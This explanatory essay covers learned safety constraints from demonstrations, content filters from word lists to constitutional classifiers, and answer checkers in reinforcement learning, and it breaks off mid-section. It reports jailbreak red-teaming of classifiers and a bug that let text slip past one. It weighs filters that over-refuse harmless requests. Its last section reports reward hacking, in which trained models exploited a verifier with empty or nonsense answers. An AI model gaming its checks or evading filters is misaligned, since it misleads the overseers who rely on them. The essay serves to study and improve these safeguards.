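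For each square that no demonstrator visited, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of the routes that cross it:

| Unvisited square | Probability of crossing it, no constraints | After forbidding bottom middle |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom middle | 99.0% | – |
| Top middle | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| Top left | 0.03% | 1.9% |
| Top right | 0.03% | 1.9% |

Forbidding a square removes every route through it and makes all the others more likely. The algorithm forbids the square that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated route. In this example, it forbids the bottom-middle square, which raises the probability of the demonstrated route from 1% to 97%.

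The algorithm then repeats the calculation. Forbidding the top-middle square as well would raise the figure to 100%, but a stopping rule rejects such small gains. The rule uses the KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between expected and observed routes. In their main tests, Scobee and Sastry required each new constraint to reduce this divergence by more than 0.1. The bottom-middle square reduces it by 4.6 and the top-middle square by only 0.03. Without a limit of this kind, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything that no demonstrator did. The output is a list of squares, so people can read and edit it as easily as a hand-written rule.

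Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. To get the reward, they first recorded people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its squares, and it marked three other squares by mistake. The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so if one careless walker in a hundred crosses a dangerous square, the algorithm can't forbid that square.

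### Unvisited dangers and mere preferences

Suppose the top-middle square of the small grid is an open shaft. The ten demonstrators would have walked the same way without it, so the algorithm doesn't mark the square as forbidden. A robot that later has to go from the top-left corner to the top-right would take the shortest route, straight into the shaft. Scobee and Sastry saw a harmless version of this in a nine-by-nine grid, where the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm missed the ban because a walker heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever move that way.

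The opposite error is a false alarm. The bottom-middle square may be safe but muddy, and the demonstrators may avoid it to keep their shoes clean. The assumed reward counts only steps, so the algorithm forbids the square. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, point out that their own method learns an overly cautious constraint if an expert departs from the assumed behaviour for reasons other than safety. Recording people on the empty floor reduces the problem, because a reward learned there can already reflect some of their habits.

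More demonstrations of the same task will not reveal a constraint that never affects the expert's route. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the set of constraints that would explain the expert's behaviour. A route that earns more than the expert's must break a constraint, but one that earns less gives no evidence either way. In two of their four test grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some true constraints had no effect on the expert's best route.

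Demonstrations of different tasks help more. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In the grid, people walking from the top-left corner to the top-right would go around the shaft and so reveal it. The paper states conditions under which a robot that obeys the learned constraint is also safe on new tasks, but its analysis ignores errors from having a limited number of demonstrations.

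A more cautious approach tracks what the demonstrations leave uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) classifies a state as surely unsafe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids it, and surely safe only if they all allow it. If the demonstrators always take the best permitted route, the bottom-middle square is surely unsafe, the five squares on the demonstrated route are surely safe, and the top row is unknown. A robot that keeps to the surely safe squares avoids the shaft but can't start the new task. The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets engineers choose a confidence level. With few demonstrations, the constraint is strict and the robot performs poorly, so the engineers add demonstrations until it performs acceptably.

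### When failure can no longer be avoided

A walker in the grid can stop on any square, but a moving car can't stop at once. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that this changes what the algorithm learns. They distinguish two sets of states:

- The failure set *F* contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as a car touching a wall.
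- The backward reachable tube of *F* contains every state from which failure is inevitable. Whatever the controller does from there, some disturbance, such as wind, can push the machine into *F*.

The tube always includes the failure set. For the braking car from the previous section, which slows down at up to 5 m/s², the failure set is *d* ≤ 0, where *d* is the distance to the wall. The tube also includes every state with *d* < *v*²/10, where *v* is the car's speed, so at 10 m/s it starts 10 m from the wall.

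A demonstrator who never fails also never enters the tube, because entering it would lead to failure. The best ways to drive while avoiding the wall are therefore the same as the best ways to drive while avoiding the whole tube, so safe demonstrations can't show which of the two the driver was trying to avoid.

Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised algorithm returns exactly the tube. The algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the states the demonstrator visits from those visited by a learner with no constraints. The proof assumes that both try every option at least occasionally. The learner then visits every state, and the demonstrator visits every state except those in the tube, so a perfect classifier can identify the tube.

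To test this with an imperfect algorithm, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to avoid a round obstacle while disturbances pushed it sideways, forwards or backwards. One version was agile, and the other had less than half the range of speed and steering control. For each version, they collected about 150 demonstrations, ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm, and compared the result with a tube computed on a grid of 8 million points. The learned regions resembled the tubes, and the region for the less agile car was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations hardly covered.

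For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The car could reverse at a speed of 0.9, while the disturbances could push it at no more than about 0.85, so it could nearly always back away. The other car could reverse at only 0.1. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which made the algorithms seem to recover the failure set itself. This may also explain early successes such as *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which transferred a learned constraint to robots with different bodies.

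### From a car to a lorry

Suppose engineers learn a constraint from people driving the car towards the wall. At 10 m/s, it forbids any distance below 10 m. They install it in a lorry with half the braking power, 2.5 m/s², which needs 20 m to stop from that speed. A simple filter checks the current state and brakes fully at the edge of the forbidden region, so it lets the lorry continue at 10 m/s until it is 10 m from the wall. The speed at the wall follows from

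*v*² = 10² − 2 · 2.5 · 10 = 50

and the lorry crashes at 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h. From 20 m to 10 m, the filter treats the lorry as safe although nothing can prevent the crash.

The written constraint "do not touch the wall" applies to both the car and the lorry. To use it for the lorry, engineers still have to put the lorry's braking power into the hand-derived formula, where it is a single number. The learned region has no such number to change, because the car's braking power affected the shape of the whole region. A hand-written table of the car's safe distances would also fail on the lorry, but anyone who knew the lorry's stopping distance could see the problem by reading the table.

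Whether the lorry crashes depends on how the software uses the learned region. A planner could simulate the lorry's own motion and reject every route that enters the region. The lorry would then start braking at 20 m and stop in time, because the region includes the wall. In this case the learned constraint substitutes for the failure set, and the planner calculates when the lorry must brake. Qadri and colleagues are more worried about robots that learn by trial and error. They expect a less agile car to enter unsafe states during training if it uses the agile car's constraint.

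Applying the lorry's constraint to the car would be safe, but the car would have to keep 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, twice the distance it needs.

As a possible remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid. For the car and the lorry, those would be the states the car avoids. The forbidden region comes close to matching the wall only if some of the machines can stop almost instantly.

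Research on learning rewards also supports using varied machines. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that a learned reward must match the true one up to a constant to be reliable under new dynamics and constraints. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods using demonstrations from only one kind of dynamics increasingly stalled as the test systems became more diverse.

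### Separate constraints or adjusted rewards

Engineers could also lower the reward for whatever the demonstrators avoid, instead of inferring a constraint. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an unsafe route earns a reward of 2 and a safe one earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe route explains this choice, since 2 − 1.5 is less than 1. In a new environment, the unsafe route might earn 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The unsafe route then still earns 1 after the penalty, so the robot takes it. A hard constraint would forbid the unsafe route regardless of its reward.

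Inferring the separate constraint takes more data. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*)², where *γ* is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to the current one. With *γ* = 0.9, the bound is 100 times as large. For both approaches, the bound grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and quadruples when the permitted error is halved. These results apply to finite grids.

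In four test grids, Yue, Wang and colleagues raised the reward at the goal and increased the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%. The adjusted rewards led to unsafe behaviour in the changed grids, while the learned constraints kept the robot safe. Their proof covers only actions that are unsafe in both the old and the new environment, so it does not guarantee safety against new dangers.

### Dangers without a definition

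The case for learned constraints is strongest where the alternative is a crude rule or no rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the right limits depend on traffic, road conditions and weather. Qadri and colleagues mention off-road vehicles that must avoid terrain that would flip them over. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), constraints learned among very defensive drivers at a simulated road junction still prevented violations among very aggressive ones. The method needed about 200 demonstrations before the car also performed its task well.

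Collecting the data can be dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) note in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that many methods let the robot break the unknown constraint while exploring to learn it. Their method uses only safe demonstrations. It learns how the robot moves, simulates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the expert was avoiding. In simulations it was safer than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. Errors in the learned motion model can distort the inferred constraint, and the paper analyses by how much when the constraint's general form is known.

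Recovering the tube helps in building a safety filter, because the states outside it form the largest possible safe set. Yang and Sibai use a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a neural barrier function on those labels. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, the resulting filters did about as well as filters trained with the true labels.

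Proving that such a filter is safe is much harder. A verifier can still check invariance, but checking containment requires a definition of failure, and engineers turned to demonstrations because they didn't have one. They can at least write down the constraints they know, such as walls and speed limits, and enforce them alongside the learned constraint.

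## Content filters: from word lists to language-model classifiers

A content filter decides whether to let through a piece of text, such as a forum comment, a web page in a training set or a chatbot's answer. Abuse and dangerous advice are easier to recognise than to define. Engineers first approximated them with lists of words, then with classifiers trained on labelled comments. Some of the strongest current filters are language models that apply a policy written in ordinary sentences. People can read and edit this policy, as they could a word list, but they lose the guarantees that the filter will act on every listed case and that an edit will affect only the cases it covers.

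### Word lists and the C4 corpus

A blocklist of web addresses identifies dangerous items directly, while a word list contains words that tend to appear in them. The difference mattered in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to train language models such as T5. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

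By the totals in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion words (21%). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, sorted into 50 groups by topic, only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% of pages may have deserved removal, since the list was also meant to catch hateful text, but many were plainly removed by mistake. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage, were especially likely to be removed.

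The list also removed 42% of the pages whose most likely dialect was African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so these rates are rough. The model may also have associated some words on the list with a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap.

The list still met its worst-case guarantee that no page with a listed word would remain. But that guarantee fit the goal poorly, because listed words can appear in harmless text and people can write hateful text without them. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to clean web text. By then many filters already used trained classifiers instead, and some newer ones keep a word list only as a first stage.

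### Toxicity classifiers and functional tests

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Developers usually measured its accuracy on held-out comments from the same collection, which can hide that the classifier has learned a crude rule that happens to work there. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses functional tests, a method from software engineering. Each test is a set of short cases that check one behaviour, such as recognising a threat or not flagging harmless profanity.

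The researchers chose 29 behaviours to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful messages, and the other eleven contain harmless messages that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Annotators checked the labels, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous cases, leaving 3,728.

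The suite tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, trained on different collections of tweets. The other two were the commercial products Perspective, from Google Jigsaw, and SiftNinja, from Two Hat. The table shows the share of cases each classifier labeled correctly on five of the tests.

| Messages | Correct verdict | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
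|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs used as insults | hateful | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | harmless | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Criticism that quotes hate | harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | harmless | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless messages mean little, because it also let through 91% of the hateful ones. The other three classifiers seem to have learned something close to a word list. An actual list containing these slurs would have blocked every insult, but its main fault is that it would also have wrongly blocked every reclaimed use. The classifiers misjudged most of the reclaimed uses too, and they lost the list's guarantee because they missed between a third and three-fifths of the insults.

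Functional tests are a practical way to check whether a learned filter still does what a rule used to do, but they are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Perspective recognised all 133 direct threats, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 2.3% on its miss rate for similar messages. But the 133 cases appear to be 19 sentences repeated for seven groups, and if the repeats pass or fail together, the bound rises to about 15%. Röttger and colleagues note more generally that a good score shows that a model lacks one particular weakness and does not establish a strength.

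These results describe the classifiers available at the time. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with up to 27 tests in each, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied such tests to a general-purpose language model. By then, developers could specify a filter's behavior with instructions as well as examples.

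### From a written constitution to a classifier

The AI company Anthropic builds filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main threat is a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all questions in a field, so someone without expertise could use it through every stage of a long project. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters designed to block universal jailbreaks.

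The process starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of restricted topics, such as acquiring controlled chemicals, and permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers on every topic. Another model discards any refusals among the answers.

Programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples to produce more of them, and another model generates new attacks in the style of known ones. The engineers add ordinary harmless requests from contractors, then train language models on the whole collection. The permitted topics matter as much as the restricted ones, because the classifier learns from them what it should not block.

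One classifier checks the user's input. A second checks the answer as the guarded model writes it, estimating after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read a reply as it appears, but if it is cut off, they have already seen the part before the cut. In a test on 10,000 attack outputs, the cut came too late in 117 cases.

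Anyone can read the constitution, but the classifier doesn't use it in operation. It relies on what it learned from the examples, so the constitution shows what the engineers intended but doesn't guarantee any particular verdict.

### Two systems in the 2025 study

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and their best-known results are split between them. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, with payments of up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. Participants had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

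The second system used smaller classifiers, a larger set of permitted topics and a constitution about chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automated attacks, including types absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Ordinary users could tolerate this system, but the participants never attacked it. Only automated tests suggested that it was as strong as the first system, which had withstood determined human attackers.

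One participant did seem to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised a flag. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it on its own would not have revealed the error.

### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed a weakness in judging questions and answers separately, since an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. This was harder to get past but needed 50% more compute than the previous generation.

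To save compute, a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it escalates exchanges rather than refusing them.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses the numbers the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. If *ψ* is the list of those numbers at one token, the probe calculates

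*p*(harmful) = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers average over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. For escalated exchanges, the final score is 55% probe and 45% classifier. The probe costs almost nothing, but it reads the internal numbers of one particular model, so a new Claude model presumably needs a newly trained probe.

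They tested four systems with eight target questions. A "serious breach" in the table is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. "Cost" is the amount of computing the filter uses relative to the previous generation.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaches | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
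| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

If the previous generation added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as the second system of 2025 did, the new one adds less than 1%. The refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow run on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

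The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious breach, the lowest rate in the table. But with so few breaches, chance could explain the difference. If the final system were as breakable as the earlier two-stage one, 198,000 independent attempts would produce one breach or none 48% of the time. At the previous generation's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. Real attempts are also not independent, because people build on what has worked before. In addition, the researchers changed the questions and payments between rounds.

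If one programme finds no universal jailbreak, that doesn't show that none exists. No one had found one for the 2025 prototype, but participants found four attacks on the previous generation that worked on all eight questions. They found no universal jailbreak for the first two-stage system, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In the published tests, nobody has yet found one for the final system.

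### Ten harmful messages in a million

A false-alarm rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how rare the real targets are. Suppose a service receives one million messages a day and ten of them are harmful. If the filter catches a share *c* of harmful messages and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the share of flagged messages that are harmful is

10*c* / (10*c* + 999,990*f*)

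Take *c* as 95%, the block rate from the automated tests of 2025, so that the filter catches 9.5 harmful messages on an average day. With the false-alarm rate from the same study, 0.38%, it also flags 3,800 harmless ones. Only one flagged message in 401 is harmful. At the 2026 rate of 0.05%, it flags 500 harmless messages, and one in 54 is harmful. (Both studies measured all refusals, but almost all of them must be false alarms if harmful messages are this rare.)

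Catching every harmful message would raise the share of flagged messages that are harmful only from one in 54 to one in 51. For half of the flagged messages to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A flag is therefore weak evidence against the sender, and suspending accounts automatically would punish dozens of innocent people for every guilty one. The drop from 3,800 flags to 500 is still useful, because a small team could read 500 messages a day.

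Misses are also hard to measure because harmful messages are rare. This service would need 300 days to receive the 3,000 harmful messages needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. Developers test with artificial attacks instead, so the 95% figure describes those attacks and may not hold for the ten harmful messages that arrive each day.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

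One response to so many false alarms is to make each one less harmful to the user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a less capable Claude model usually answered flagged requests, so people with innocent questions still got help, though of lower quality. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected this way because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon.

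*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A low score could reflect the filter or Opus 4.8's performance rather than Fable 5's ability, and testers could not readily tell which model had answered.

Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 temporarily and brought it back with a new filter against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, this filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by contrast, reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly benefiting students and people with everyday health questions.

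Anthropic still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design mostly go to the weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research. This most affects specialists whose legitimate work closely resembles dangerous work, much as C4's word list removed pages about medicine and sexuality. The classifier is more precise than the list was, but it will inevitably misjudge some legitimate requests.

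### Does editing the text restore local edits?

Changing the constitutional classifier for the August update took several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use content. The announcement gives no miss rate for the old or the new version.

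Engineers can add a line such as "explaining the side effects of common medicines" to a constitution without changing the rest of the text, but they then have to retrain the classifier, which may change any of its other decisions.

A filter that reads the policy at run time doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released two such models, which anyone can download and adapt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as taking a policy and the content to be checked, reasoning about how the policy applies, and returning a label. The developer can read the reasoning. A changed policy takes effect with the next message, and one model can serve a game forum and a medical site under different rules.

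OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models where a subject is too subtle for small classifiers, or where developers have too few examples to train one and can accept some delay. On two public collections of labelled messages, the larger model reached F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 79.8% and 81.0%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of messages that should be flagged and are.

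Applying several policies at once is harder. On OpenAI's internal test of this, the larger model was 46.3% accurate and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that their trained classifiers blocked more attacks than a larger model with instructions in its prompt, refused fewer ordinary requests and used less computing power.

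When a model reads the policy at run time, edits take effect quickly, but nobody can list in advance which verdicts an edit will change. The model reads the policy as a whole, so a new sentence about medicines can alter how it interprets an older one about poisons. The rewording tests by Weng, Feng and Xie showed that verdicts can change even when the policy's meaning does not, though stronger models seem less prone to this.

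Developers can measure an edit's side effects by keeping a collection of messages with agreed verdicts, much like HateCheck, and running it before and after every edit. If 3,000 independent messages keep their verdicts, the edit probably changes the verdict on fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages of that kind. This takes an afternoon with a model that reads a written policy, while a retrained classifier needs the same check after weeks of work. If a particular text must always or never pass, a short hand-written list that overrides the model is safer.

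### A word list that decides what the classifier sees

Running a language model on every text takes a lot of compute, so many filters use a lighter first stage to choose which texts the model will judge. In Anthropic's system, this first stage is a probe. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a small classifier that recognises high-risk topics. Other designs use a word list.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this design to training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, making a filter on questions and answers easy to remove. They wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from entering the model, and targeted biology text as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons.

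The list has 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted them from 15,231 scientific papers, and the researchers kept only those that were sufficiently typical of the target papers. People can read and edit the list even though no person wrote it. A document with fewer than two listed terms goes into the training set. A classifier judges the rest and can admit them too, which makes this an overrule design.

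The classifier reviews only documents that contain enough terms from the word list. In the main training set of 410 million documents, 91.6% had too few, so about 375 million entered without further review and the classifier checked at most 8.4%. This kept the cost of filtering below 1% of the cost of training, but even a better classifier cannot catch a document that the list lets through.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered in different ways. The table compares the list alone with the two-stage filter, each applied throughout training. A model that guessed would score about 25% on the hazard-related questions.

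| Filter | Hazard-related questions (lower is better) | General knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The word list provided most of the benefit. Letting the classifier release harmless documents reduced protection by about half a percentage point and raised general knowledge by almost two points, though differences this small between single models may partly be due to chance. The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 training steps. They could still use that kind of information when it appeared in the prompt, which a filter on training data cannot prevent.

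On labelled test documents, the list flagged 98% of the documents it should have flagged (the targets), and 44–58% of the documents it flagged were targets. The first test set consisted of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the list missed about 194 of its 9,782 targets. The second set added 1,027 targets from the web, and the share the list caught rose from 98.0% to 98.2%. The number of misses stayed at about 194, so the list appears to have caught all the added web pages.

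The researchers had drawn those web pages from documents that the list had already flagged, so this result was almost certain. The test therefore doesn't measure performance on dangerous pages that use everyday words, or only one listed term.

To measure those misses, someone would have to take a random sample of the documents that skipped review and judge them by other means. If a sample of 30,000 contained no targets, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 10,000 documents. Among 375 million documents, that would still allow up to 37,500 misses.

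## Answer checkers in training: from matching rules to learned verifiers

Developers train language models to reason by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding the responses that an automatic checker accepts. Hand-written checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones, so engineers have started to add trained models that judge answers more flexibly. Training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, so every training run amounts to a search for the checker's errors, similar to the search a content filter has to withstand from people. In the best-documented case, engineers fine-tuned a learned verifier until it scored better on a fixed test, and the model in training then learned to exploit the verifier.

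### From a verdict to a training signal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A common training method, GRPO, compares each reward *r* with the others for the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answers get an *A* of +1.73 and the rejected ones get −0.58, including any correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects. If all eight receive the same reward, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

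A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the stored answer. It may compare the two as text, as numbers within a tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. Rules that treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal can still reject 45° when the stored answer is π/4.

Here, a miss is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a correct answer that it rejects. Reward hacking means earning a high reward, intentionally or not, by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that training maximises the probability that the checker accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

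### What the matching rules delivered

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on a fixed set of answers before any training. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, generated two answers to each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label all 8,000 answers as correct or incorrect. Two people labelled 1,000 examples, 200 of them from a fifth collection on general science, and GPT-4o's labels closely matched theirs (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

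The researchers tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. At most about 1% of the answers each checker accepted were wrong (misses). The simplest checker rejected 14% of correct answers on average (false alarms), and the other two rejected 7–8%. On the general-science problems, where answers take more varied forms, the three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

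False alarms also became more common as the models improved, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can often be written in more ways. A checker that works well early in a project may therefore hold back later models.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) looked for the causes with metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. For example, adding a full stop to a correct answer leaves it correct, so a checker that then rejects it has raised a false alarm. Changing a correct whole-number answer by one makes it wrong, so a checker that accepts it has missed an error. Nobody has to judge the changed answers, because the type of change determines whether they are correct.

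Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 known answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four rule-based checkers. The first two columns of figures below cover equivalent answers of the kinds each checker is supposed to handle. The last column covers wrong answers that are off by one, where the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

| Checker | False alarms | No verdict | Misses on large numbers off by one |
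|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 0% | 12.7% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 20.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows come from the same library with different settings, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent answers. With the default settings, 93% of the false alarms came from spaces and punctuation, which are easy to fix. The misses in the second row came from a tolerance of 0.01%. The checker accepted 10,001 for 10,000 because they differ by exactly that much, but it rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000. An engineer can find this fault by reading the rule and fix it with a local edit that requires whole numbers to match exactly.

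Xin's rates do not describe ordinary use, because models produce some of these variants more often than others. Math-Verify rejected about 7% of correct answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues, compared with 20% in Xin's. Generated tests also cannot show how a checker handles cases they leave out. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, removed all measured misses from deliberately faulty checkers by making them stricter, but only on the cases that the test program had generated.

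Outside mathematics, hand-written checks can miss far more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On one benchmark for logical reasoning, the task was to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples. The checker worked as written, but it tested only whether the model labelled the examples correctly. Models trained with such rewards listed the labels instead of finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

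### A second judgement on rejected answers

Huang and colleagues next combined Math-Verify with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The rules judge every answer first, and the language model judges only those the rules reject. As in any overrule design, the language model can reduce false alarms but not misses, because it never checks the answers the rules accept. It can also add misses by accepting wrong answers that the rules rejected.

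On one of the four collections, the hybrid cut the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers rejected, from 6.5% to 3.2%. That looks like a good exchange, because for every 1,000 correct answers in the test, the hybrid accepted 33 more of them, while the number of wrong answers accepted rose from about 5 to about 14.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each checker and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with the rules alone and 57.3% after training with the hybrid. The hybrid's language model lengthened training by about a quarter, but giving the rules-only run more computing time did not close the gap.

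### The fine-tuned verifier

To reduce false alarms further, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small language model on about 20,000 of its own judgements of answers, using only judgements that matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its false-alarm rate fell from 51% to 38%. Its precision, the share of the answers it accepted that were correct, rose from 68% to 73%.

During training, the researchers regularly compared the reward with GPT-4o's verdicts on answers to 1,000 problems. The two stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the reward jumped, while the share of answers GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly empty answers or long runs of meaningless characters, which the verifier accepted.

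The table gives the scores after training with each checker. The mathematics columns show scores for the best version of the model saved during each run. "General-verifier" is a different fine-tuned verifier that another group had published.

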